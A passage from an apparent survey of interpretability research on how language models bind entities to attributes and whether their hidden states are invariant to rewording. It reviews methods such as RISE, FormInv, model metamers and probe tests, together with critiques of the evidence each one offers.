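A more direct test exchanged the tags. Feng and Steinhardt couldn't observe a tag on its own, but they could subtract the average state of first attributes from the average state of second attributes. The contents cancel on average, which leaves an estimate of b_A(2) − b_A(1). Adding this difference to the first attribute's state and subtracting it from the second's swaps their tags. The table gives the accuracy of the answers, judged by the original pairing:

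| Tags exchanged | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Attributes only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping both sets of tags changes four states but preserves the match, and the answers stay correct. Swapping only one set reverses the answers. Random vectors of the same length have almost no effect, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the reversal.

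The account also predicts that swapping the position numbers of the two names, or of the two attributes, should make no difference, because the model pairs names with attributes by matching tags rather than by proximity. Researchers can test this with rotary encoding, which lets them give a stored state a new position number without changing the state itself. Swapping the names' positions hardly changed the probabilities. Swapping the attributes' positions shifted them slightly towards whichever attribute came later, regardless of the question. Feng and Steinhardt regard this as a general bias towards later text, possibly because rotary encoding tends to reduce attention to distant tokens.

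Rewriting the text as "Bob lives in Oslo, Ann lives in Rome" is a different kind of reordering, because the model computes new states. Bob and Oslo now get the first pair of tags. The account still predicts correct answers, since each person's tag matches the tag of their city.

The tags seem to generalize fairly well across kinds of prompt. On prompts with three pairs, where chance is 0.33, Feng and Steinhardt first subtracted the estimated differences between the tags, which reduced accuracy to near chance. Adding back differences estimated from the same kind of prompt raised accuracy to 0.88. Differences estimated from prompts that listed all the names before any of the countries raised it to 0.87, and differences from prompts about coloured shapes raised it to 0.71. The model seems to match tags only approximately, because accuracy fell to about 0.5, which is chance for two pairs, when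 they gave two pairs tags that were close together.

### Longer lists

In a text with two pairs, each pair is either the first or the last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that a tag for the place in the list is unreliable in the middle. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and distinguished three ways in which a model can retrieve an answer:

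- In *positional* retrieval, the state at the last token contains the group's place in the list, such as "second", and the model takes the answer from that group. This corresponds to Feng and Steinhardt's account. The place in the list is not a token position.
- In *lexical* retrieval, the state contains the word from the question, such as "Ann", and the model takes the answer from the group with that word.
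- In *reflexive* retrieval, the state contains a pointer to the answer word itself, which works only if that word occurs in the text.

Reflexive retrieval is useful when the answer to a question is the earlier word of a pair. Suppose the text contains "Ann loves pie" and the question is "Who loves pie?" The state at "Ann" can't contain any information about "pie", because attention reaches only earlier tokens. The model therefore can't find Ann by searching for a name whose state contains that information.

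To separate the three, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of texts like this one:

| Place in the list | Original text | Donor text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the donor's last-token state into the run on the original text, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The model should then answer "jam" if that state contains "second group", "ale" if it contains "Ann", and "pie" if it contains a pointer to "pie". If the copied state has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

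An answer of "pie" could also mean that the donor's state already contained the answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the donor with "cod", which doesn't occur in the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the state at this layer, but it did when they copied the state at the next layer. The earlier state therefore seems to contain a pointer rather than the answer.

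With 20 groups, positional retrieval almost entirely determined the answer at both ends of the list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one the positional signal selected. A linear probe also identified a middle group's place less accurately as the list got longer. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model confuses tags that are close together. In the middle of the list, the model relied mostly on lexical retrieval when the question asked for the last word of a group, and on reflexive retrieval when it asked for the first.

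Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula that gives each group a score, with a broad peak around the positional place and a sharp spike for each of the other two. For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer distributions, where 1 means identical. A formula that puts everything on the exact positional place scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for guessing all groups equally. A broad positional peak alone scored about 0.76, so more than half of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 came from making the positional signal less precise. The formula predicts averages over 150 interventions, so 0.95 overstates how well it would predict a single answer.

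The earlier account fails in two ways. First, a tag for the place doesn't reliably identify a group in the middle of a long list. Second, Feng and Steinhardt held that the only information in a state that affects the answer is its content and its tag, but lexical retrieval requires the state for "ale" to contain information about Ann in particular. They had already found an exception of this kind in a multiple-choice task, where the state at the end of an option such as "Negative" also contained the option's letter.

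But the model can still answer correctly when the positional signal is weak. The experiment deliberately made the three kinds of information disagree, whereas in ordinary text they select the same group. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the right answer. The model can therefore still pair Ann with ale when the order of the list changes, even if it retrieves the pairing differently.

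They also chose one of 12 phrasings at random for each group, such as "is stored in" or "was left in", and the mix of mechanisms stayed approximately the same in the two models they tested. Adding about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups had more effect. It weakened lexical retrieval and almost eliminated the positional information for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

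### One change of meaning in many sentences

A relation can also hold between a sentence and an edited version of it. For example, negating a sentence shifts its vector, and the shift might be the same for every sentence. Here the readout takes the vectors before and after the edit, and the transformation swaps the sentence for another, possibly in another language.

In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2026) studied this in sentence-embedding models, which produce one vector per sentence for uses such as search, so their results don't cover the hidden states of models that generate text. The embeddings have length one and therefore lie on a sphere, where subtracting one from another can hide a pattern that several edits share. For example, suppose that on a circle one edit moves a sentence from 10 to 40 degrees and another edit moves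 a sentence from 100 to 130 degrees. Both edits are turns of 30 degrees, but the differences between the vectors are (−0.22, 0.47) and (−0.47, −0.22), which are perpendicular.

Their method, Rotor-Invariant Shift Estimation (RISE), works as follows:

1. For each pair of an original sentence n and its edited version v, find the direction of the shortest path from n to v along the sphere. An arrow in this direction, log_n(v), has a length equal to the angle between them.
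2. Apply a rotation R(n) that takes n to a fixed reference direction, and let it carry the arrow along.
3. Average the arrows over all M pairs, which gives the prototype p = (1/M) Σ R(n_i) log_{n_i}(v_i).
4. For a new sentence, undo its rotation and move along the sphere by the prototype's direction and angle.

In more than two dimensions, many rotations would work for the second step. For example, a globe can be rotated to bring any city to the north pole's position and then spun around the vertical axis, which turns every arrow at that position. Freenor and Alvarez use a standard rule to choose the rotation, but the rule depends on the reference direction, which is just the first coordinate axis. Whether the arrows agree can therefore depend on the choice of axes.

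The experiments covered negation, conditionals (turning "P" into "If P") and politeness in English, Spanish, Japanese, Tamil, Thai, Arabic and Zulu. GPT-4.5 wrote 1,000 sentence pairs for each combination of language and edit. A prototype of each edit, learned in one language, was used to predict the embeddings of edited sentences in all seven. Across three embedding models, the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual embeddings was 0.79 for negation, 0.78 for conditionals and 0.76 for politeness. Prototypes applied to another language kept 77 to 95 percent of the advantage over a baseline that they had in the original language.

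These similarities are hard to interpret because a sentence and its negation may already have similar embeddings. If the two embeddings are 30 degrees apart, using the original embedding as the prediction gives a similarity of 0.87. Neither of the two main comparison methods does this, so the scores don't show how much of the displacement RISE predicts.

Two simpler methods were compared with RISE. A single rotation fitted to all sentences transferred poorly between languages, with similarities of 0.25 to 0.62. But an average displacement that accounts for the sphere's geometry, without RISE's alignment step, scored 0.72 to 0.91, compared with 0.74 to 0.89 for RISE. On SICK, a set of English sentence pairs, the average displacement scored 0.83 and RISE 0.84. Another table gives RISE only 0.62 to 0.74 on SICK, depending on the model, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The displacements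 seem to have a common part, but there is little evidence that RISE's rotations are needed to find it.

Freenor and Alvarez also prove that two small edits give nearly the same result in either order, which they take as strong evidence that meaning has a linear structure. The proof doesn't support that conclusion, because it applies to any two short arrows on a sphere, whether or not they represent a change of meaning.

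### Maps between prompts

Changing the instruction that accompanies a text also changes the hidden state. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) presented the same 1,920 short stories under two prompts, "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They looked for a single map that turns the last-token state under the first prompt into the state under the second for every story. This tests for approximate equivariance, since the map may depend on the change of prompt but not on the story.

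They fitted five kinds of map, each more flexible than the one before. The first adds the same vector to every state. The second also allows a rotation or reflection and uniform scaling, the third scales each axis separately, and the fourth is any affine map. The fifth is a small neural network. On stories that they hadn't used for fitting, they calculated

R² = 1 − Σ‖h_B(s) − f(h_A(s))‖² / Σ‖h_B(s) − h_A(s)‖².

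For example, if a map reduces the total squared distance between the two sets of states from 100 to 30, R² is 0.7. An R² of 1 for the first kind of map would mean that every story has exactly the same displacement.

Across three language models, three vision-language models and six data sets, adding a fixed vector explained the largest share of the change in state. Affine maps added the next largest share, mostly in the middle and later layers. So a large part of the change is the same across inputs, and some of the rest can be predicted from the original state.

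Interventions suggest that this variation matters for the answer. Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, an image and the question "What is 2+2?" At one layer, they replaced the state with a version mapped to the prompt "How many people are in this image?" When the map only added the fixed vector, the model answered "two" for both an image with no people and one with five. When the map could also rotate and scale the state, the model answered "zero" and "five". These are selected examples, but the more flexible maps also improved the answers across the data sets.

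One test of whether the map from A to B depends on B's wording used three paraphrases of B. A map was fitted from A to each paraphrase, then tested on how well it predicted the states under the original B. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the question about emotion, these maps did almost as well as maps fitted to B itself, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, on a question about artistic style, they came close mainly in the deeper layers. The map is approximately invariant to rewording, but only in some layers. One likely reason for the weaker results in early layers is that changing the prompt barely changes the states there, so differences in wording account for a larger share of the change.

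The test lacks a comparison with a prompt with a different meaning. A map fitted from A to a question about writing style might also predict the states under the emotion prompt fairly well, for example if any change of question moves the state similarly. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the agreement between paraphrases reflects their shared meaning.

The maps also depend on the texts. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted them on one data set and applied them to another with the same pair of prompts. Maps fitted on the emotional stories worked less well on passages in different writing styles, where the fixed vector explained much less of the change in the deeper layers. Transfer in the other direction worked better. The displacement between two prompts is therefore only partly the same across kinds of text.

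## How a claim of invariance is tested

If two paraphrases produce similar hidden states, the reason may be their shared meaning, or the states for all texts may be similar. A test of invariance has to separate these explanations. It consists of five steps:

1. Fix the hidden state, readout, transformation family, inputs, distance and tolerance before looking at the test data.
2. Check that the transformations preserve the content.
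3. Compare the readout's change under rewording with its change when the content changes.
4. Repeat the comparison on inputs and whole types of transformation that played no part in choosing the readout.
5. Intervene on the readout to find out whether the later layers use it.

### Fixing the claim in advance

The smaller Llama model in the study of concept vectors has 1,024 attention heads. Suppose none of them is invariant, but each has a 1 percent chance of staying within the tolerance on a given sample of twenty rewordings. About ten will then pass by luck. A researcher who tries every head and reports the best one should therefore test that head again on new rewordings.

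Researchers who choose the tolerance after the measurement can always make it large enough for the claim to pass. Fixing choices like this in advance makes a claim less likely to pass by chance, but it doesn't show that the readout tracks the intended property.

### FormInv: eight families and three levels of certification

A readout that changes under a supposed rewording hasn't failed the test if the rewording changed the meaning. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, address this problem for mathematics, where a proof can sometimes settle whether two statements are equivalent. They started with 103 theorems from the library of Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. GPT-4o then wrote 657 rewordings, one for each applicable combination of a theorem and a family of rewordings. The eight families have three levels of certification:

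| Level | Family | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1: a named rule of proof guarantees equivalence | Notation | "n mod n" becomes "n % n" |
| T1 | Order of comparison | √x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x |
| T1 | Unpacked definition | "prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors" |
| T1 | Equivalent statement | The same theorem in another mathematical vocabulary |
| T2: equivalence depends on the context | Synonyms | One word replaces another |
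| T2 | Quantifiers | "for every" becomes "for any" |
| T2 | Active and passive | "n divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by n" |
| T3: people judge equivalence | Connectives | "if and only if" becomes "exactly when" |

One rewording of a theorem left out necessary context, the kind of number the theorem applied to. It stated only that the square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number. This is true for real numbers but not for all complex numbers, since the absolute value of i squares to 1 and i squares to −1. A Claude model answered "false" and gave this counterexample.

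The certification applies to the rule, not to each sentence. Lean verified the original theorems but not the 657 rewordings. Thomas and Thomas checked the rewordings with computer algebra, fixed templates and human reading, including expert review of every unpacked definition and equivalent statement. Their 18 additional Lean proofs cover only examples.

A rewording can therefore belong to a T1 family and still be wrong. One theorem concerns a structure in which a + b = b + a by definition. The rewording should have spelled out that definition, but it listed only other properties of the structure, so the statement became false. Connectives caused more errors. If a number divides two others, it also divides their sum. In one rewording, the number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each", which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 connective rewordings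 and found an error of this kind in 7.

An automatic check can also flag a rewording if at least six of nine models get it wrong after getting the original right. With four models and a threshold of three, the check flagged 4 of 129 groups of problems in MathCheck, a published benchmark. Removing those groups moved GPT-4o from second to fourth of the four models, because it had given the expected answer to three of the faulty rewordings.

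The check can detect an error only if the error changes the correct answer. When Thomas and Thomas read some of MathCheck, they found four other faulty groups that the check had missed because the models still gave the expected answers. The check could also remove a correct rewording that most models misunderstand, which would make the models look more invariant than they are.

### Separating sensitivity to wording from low accuracy

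As with InvariantBench, a low rate of full consistency may partly reflect low accuracy. For example, seven independent answers are all correct 75 percent of the time at 96 percent accuracy, but 35 percent at 86 percent accuracy.

Thomas and Thomas reduce this problem by considering only theorems that a model judges correctly in their original wording. They then measure the share of these theorems for which the model misjudges at least one rewording that passed the audit. On 43 theorems that all the models judged correctly in the original wording, this share ranged from 4.7 percent for DeepSeek V3 to 41.9 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. When they sampled each answer eight times, most of Haiku's failures recurred, so randomness in sampling explains few of them.

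This is good evidence that some models' answers depend on wording, but like any test of answers, it doesn't locate the cause inside the model.

### Who decides what preserves meaning?

One objection to tests of this kind is that they are circular. Testing whether a model represents meaning independently of wording requires texts already sorted by meaning. The test can't fail if the tested model does the sorting, and if people or other models do it, the test measures agreement with their judgement, which may be uncertain. For example, two people who annotated 30 FormInv rewordings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

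Formal certification partly answers the objection. Lean can verify a proof that a ≥ b is equivalent to b ≤ a without relying on the judgment of an annotator or language model. But somebody still has to decide which formula a sentence expresses. For instance, GPT-4o reworded a theorem about the numbers that 0 divides so that it described a number that "is divided by zero". This replaces a relation between two numbers with an undefined operation, even though it looks like an ordinary change to the passive voice.

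Whether a statement is true can also depend on convention. Lean's library defines the square root of a negative number as 0, so √x ≥ 0 holds there for every real x. A reader who considers √−1 undefined could reject the statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in one order and rejected it in the other, which is inconsistent under either convention.

Provable equivalence is also too broad a criterion for rewording. Any two theorems are provably equivalent because both are provable, so "2 + 2 = 4" would count as a rewording of the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Certification therefore has to accept only certain proofs, such as those that reverse a comparison or replace a term with its definition. Choosing which proofs to accept again requires a judgement about meaning, but the judgement is explicit and others can inspect it.

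Outside mathematics, few sentences have an agreed formal version. Lean can't settle whether "main language" means the same as "official language".

An invariance claim is relative to a list of transformations, so the objection is weaker than it first appears. Anyone can check whether a readout changes by at most 0.5 on a published list of pairs without judging what the sentences mean. That judgement is needed only to conclude that the readout represents meaning, and this conclusion is stronger if the readout also passes on a list that someone else compiled by a different method.

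### A misleading cosine similarity of 0.98

Suppose a researcher compares the questions about France's official language and its currency, each in two phrasings. Here are four invented states:

A₁ = (20, 2, 1) and A₂ = (20, −2, 0.9) for the language question,

B₁ = (20, 2, −1) and B₂ = (20, −2, −0.9) for the currency question.

| Pair | What differs | Cosine similarity | Distance | Change in third entry |
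|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂ | Phrasing | 0.980 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| B₁, B₂ | Phrasing | 0.980 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| A₁, B₁ | Topic | 0.995 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A₂, B₂ | Topic | 0.996 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| A₁, B₂ | Both | 0.976 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| A₂, B₁ | Both | 0.976 | 4.4 | 1.9 |

The two phrasings of the language question have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the language and currency questions are even more similar when their phrasing matches. The 0.98 is therefore not strong evidence of invariance. All the similarities are high because every state has 20 as its first entry, and this entry dominates the calculation.

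The *within-to-between ratio* corrects for this. It divides the largest change between phrasings of one question by the smallest change between different questions. For the whole state it is 4.0/1.8, or about 2.2, so rewording can move the state more than a change of topic does. For the third entry it is 0.1/1.8, or about 0.06. The definition of an invariant requires the gap between contents to be more than four times the tolerance, so the ratio must be below 0.25. Of the two, only the third entry meets this requirement.

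The problem also appears when we subtract the average state, (20, 0, 0), before calculating the cosine similarity. The two phrasings of the language question then have a similarity of −0.63, while the two questions in the first phrasing have a similarity of 0.60.

Another baseline is how similar a network's activations are for unrelated inputs. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) accepted two inputs as matching inside a network only if their activations were far more similar than those of randomly chosen pairs.

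With thousands of questions, a single faulty rewording can determine the largest change. The average change is less sensitive to such errors, but it supports only a claim about the average. A low ratio also doesn't show why the readout separates the questions. It may be responding to the word "currency" instead of the topic.

### Controls for words, edit size and chance

Shared words are the simplest alternative explanation for passing the test. "In France, what is the official language?" has exactly the same words as the original question, while a question about South American rivers shares only a few. A readout based only on which words occur would therefore separate the rewording from the different question. Researchers can check how well a count of shared words separates the pairs. They can also choose harder pairs, in which the rewording shares fewer words with the original than the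 meaning-changing edit does.

The edits that change the meaning should also be as small as the rewordings. If a rewording replaces one word and a change of meaning replaces the whole sentence, a readout could pass the test by responding to how much text changed. Replacing "France" with "Spain" is a better comparison for a one-word rewording.

For FormInv, Thomas and Thomas wrote a false version of each of 50 theorems by making a single edit, such as removing an assumption or shifting a boundary by one, and gave a counterexample. Models judged about 93 percent of these false statements correctly, compared with about 98 percent of blatant negations, so the subtle edits are a harder test. The same pairs could be used to check whether a readout of hidden states changes more for the false version than for a true rewording.

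Comparing a readout with a random subspace of the same size helps to detect readouts that are stable only because they contain very little of the state. This comparison is weak if the researcher searched for the best subspace, because a search can fit chance patterns in the data. Running the same search on shuffled data, where rewordings are paired with the wrong originals, shows how good a result the search can produce without any real invariant.

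### Holding out whole types of rewording

Stability under familiar kinds of rewording doesn't always extend to new kinds. The invariant atoms, for example, had weaker results on simplified and verbose rewordings.

FormInv found similar differences in models' answers. On an initial set of 50 theorems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7 percent of items with a reversed comparison, while GPT-4o failed none. On items with unpacked definitions, Sonnet failed 6 percent and GPT-4o failed 10 percent. These rates are uncertain because some families of rewordings have only about 25 items. On the full set of 103 theorems, Sonnet's failure rate for reversed comparisons was 8.3 percent. Still, a random sample of rewordings from familiar families could easily miss a weakness that appears only in another family.

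A complete test also holds out questions, and it varies the questions and the wording separately. If a probe succeeds on familiar questions in their original wording but fails on new questions in new wording, either change could have caused the failure. To separate the two effects, the researcher also needs to test the probe on the new questions in their original wording.

### An honesty direction on paraphrased questions

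This problem affects a result in Zolfaghari (2026), *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. For each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and another copy on plausible wrong answers. The study then used linear probes to distinguish the "honest" copy's hidden states, averaged over all tokens, from those of the "dishonest" copy.

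The measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen state from one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen state from the other. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. At the best layer, the AUC was at least 0.9997 for every model.

Zolfaghari then reworded 106 held-out questions in three ways and scored them along the direction learned from the original questions:

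| Rewording | AUC across models |
|---|---|
| Replacing words | 0.53–0.59 |
| Restructuring the sentence | 0.53–0.59 |
| Translating into another language and back | 0.52–0.58 |

Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends substantially on how the training questions are phrased. But Zolfaghari doesn't report an AUC for the same 106 questions in their original wording, so the test changes both the questions and the wording.

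Other results suggest that new questions alone are not the cause. In a control where no question appeared in both the training and test data, AUC fell by at most 0.0192. Probes trained on TruthfulQA also reached an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.

The copies in the paraphrase test may also have had different fine-tuning settings from those in the main experiment, because Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment. Fine-tuning leaves a strong trace even when the data is unrelated to honesty. When Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies on random data, probes could distinguish them with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. If Zolfaghari took the direction from one pair of copies and ran the paraphrases through another, the direction might have failed even on the original wording.

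The three rows of the table are also surprisingly similar. Replacing a few words should usually disturb a phrasing-dependent readout less than translating the whole question twice. With about a hundred questions, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.06, so small differences between rows would be hard to detect. But if light rewording had left much of the signal intact, the AUC in the first row should have been clearly higher. The similarity between the rows makes an explanation common to all three conditions, such as the change of copies, more plausible.

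The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about near-perfect probe scores, but it is weak evidence that rewording caused the failure. Scoring the original 106 questions with the same copies would largely resolve the uncertainty. Even a perfectly stable reading would only identify which copy had produced a state, not show that a single model has an invariant for honesty.

### Interventions and the length of the edit

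If a readout passes these tests, an intervention can show whether the later layers use it. Longer edits usually have larger effects, which complicated the swaps between sentences, so the main control is to scale the rewording edit and the meaning-changing edit to the same length. An edit of that length in a random direction then shows how much of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model.

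Zolfaghari's intervention illustrates the danger of large edits. It added multiples of the honesty direction to the honest copy's states while the model answered 60 questions. One unit was as long as the average state itself. These are the shares of wrong answers for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Edit | −2 units | −1 unit | None | +1 unit | +2 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 55% | 78% | 53% | 80% | 80% |

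If the direction controlled honesty, edits in opposite directions should have had opposite effects. Instead, an edit of one unit either way increased the share of wrong answers by about the same amount. The edits had probably damaged the model, and many of the sample outputs consisted of repeated words or fragments. Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion from the experiment.

Even a clean intervention can't replace the earlier steps. Function vectors, for example, strongly affect the answer but change with the format of the prompt.

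### Searching for inputs that a network treats as the same

The tests so far start with a list of transformations. One can also start with a representation and search for different inputs that produce it. Such a search can reveal invariances that nobody thought to test.

Testing invariance with *metamers* comes from research on vision and hearing, where the term means physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. Feather and colleagues generated *model metamers*, which are different inputs with nearly the same activations at some stage of a network. They recorded the activations for a natural image or sound, then repeatedly adjusted random noise until its activations nearly matched.

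Suppose a network takes two numbers and computes only their sum. The reference input (3, 1) gives 4. If the search starts from (5, −3), which gives 2, gradient descent changes both numbers equally and arrives at (6, −2), which also gives 4 and is therefore a metamer of (3, 1). In a network that processes its input strictly layer by layer, two inputs with exactly the same activations at one stage have the same activations at every later stage, so the set of metamers stays the same or grows with depth.

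Feather and colleagues showed people metamers from ten image-recognition networks and asked them to choose among 16 categories. People recognised fewer of the metamers generated from later network stages, and their accuracy was near chance for the last stages, although the networks still assigned the metamers to the original class. Human recognition was also much lower for late-stage metamers from two networks that recognise spoken words. So the networks are invariant to differences that matter to people. People found metamers easier to recognise when other networks could recognise them too, which suggests that each network has some invariances of its own that the task doesn't require.

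Many of these metamers look like noise. They disprove the claim that a network shares human invariances across all possible images, but not the claim that it shares them across natural photographs. A later method, *MAME*, adds feedback from human observers to the search for metamers.

### Excessive invariance

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for pairs of images that people assign to different classes but that have the same representation in a network. For such pairs, the readout stays the same although the content differs, which violates the second condition in the definition of an invariant.

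They built an image classifier F that is fully reversible, so one can reconstruct the image from its final state. The state has two parts. The classifier uses z_s, which contains one score per class, and ignores the rest, z_n. Jacobsen and colleagues took z_s from one image and z_n from another and ran the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n).

The new image looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. This reversible network was about as accurate as standard classifiers of the time. Gradient descent found nearly the same failure in an ordinary, non-reversible network.

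Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the class but not for using every feature that distinguishes the classes. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the class from z_n, and train the main network to make that classifier fail. Information about the class then has to move into z_s.

Training a network to be more stable can make it more likely to ignore changes that alter the true class. Suppose the class of a grey square changes from "dark" to "light" at a brightness of 0.5. A classifier that must ignore all changes of up to 0.2 has to give the same answer at 0.4 and 0.6, so it gets one of them wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes are more vulnerable to changes that alter the true class. *Fundamental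 Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) identifies small changes that some classifiers provably ignore but that lead people to assign the image to another class.

Training on faulty paraphrases could have a similar effect on language models. For example, a model trained on paraphrases that swap "if" and "exactly when" would learn to ignore a real difference in meaning.

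### Recovering what a layer ignores

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, developed a way to display a layer's invariances on realistic images. They first trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code z̄ and reconstructs the image from it. A reversible network t then takes this code and the state z of the layer under study, and computes

v = t(z̄ | z).

The training makes v independent of z, so v contains only information the layer has discarded. Rombach and colleagues display this information by keeping z fixed, drawing many random values of v, running t backwards and decoding the results into images. The images show which features z contains, because those stay the same while the others vary.

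In FaceNet, a face-recognition network, pose varied more in deeper layers, as is desirable, but glasses remained visible at every layer. Adding or removing glasses also changed the network's final representation considerably. Rombach and colleagues infer that FaceNet uses glasses to identify people and may fail to recognise someone who puts them on.

Unlike the metamer search, this method is designed to exclude unnatural images. It is therefore more informative about ordinary inputs, but it can miss an invariance that appears only outside its training images. Its results also depend on how well the additional networks have learned to represent the images.

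### Shared invariances in language models

A search of this kind is harder with text. Different prompts almost surely have different last-token states, so exact metamers of the whole state normally don't exist. The search has to be for texts with nearly the same state or the same value of a readout. Gradient descent also doesn't work directly, because no series of small steps leads from one word to another.

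In *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, Rawal and Toneva (2023) used lists of permitted edits to find the edited version of each text that changed a reference model's output probabilities least. One list contained synonym replacements, and another contained swaps of letters in the middle of words. They then gave the original and edited texts to a second model and checked whether its prediction stayed the same.

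Two models can share an invariance even if they label the same input differently. Suppose one model labels "This game is a killer" as inoffensive and a stricter model labels it offensive. If neither label changes when "slayer" replaces "killer", both models are invariant to this edit. A more sensitive measure of shared invariance also compares how much the edit changes each model's probabilities, and in which direction.

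The measure can reveal differences between models that are not apparent from their accuracy. BERT, an early language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93 percent accuracy, and its compressed version, DistilBERT, did so with 89.5 percent. DistilBERT shared many of BERT's invariances to synonyms but substantially fewer of its invariances to typing errors.

Rawal and Toneva found that, among five sizes of BERT, larger models usually shared the invariances of both small and large models, while small models were less likely to share those of large ones. Larger models also did better in a comparison of GPT-2 with OpenAI's InstructGPT models, but it used only 100 texts. Rawal and Toneva suggest that a wide variety of invariances may contribute to the success of large models. A simpler explanation is that larger models change their predictions less often under small edits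 of any kind, so they would score highly with every reference model even without sharing particular invariances.

Rawal and Toneva measured outputs, so their results don't show whether the hidden states have anything in common. One could adapt their search to look for edits that leave a readout of a hidden state unchanged, then ask people whether the meaning has changed. If even one of these edits clearly changed the meaning, the readout wouldn't be selective for meaning. Finding no such edit would be weaker evidence, because the search covers only the edits on its list.
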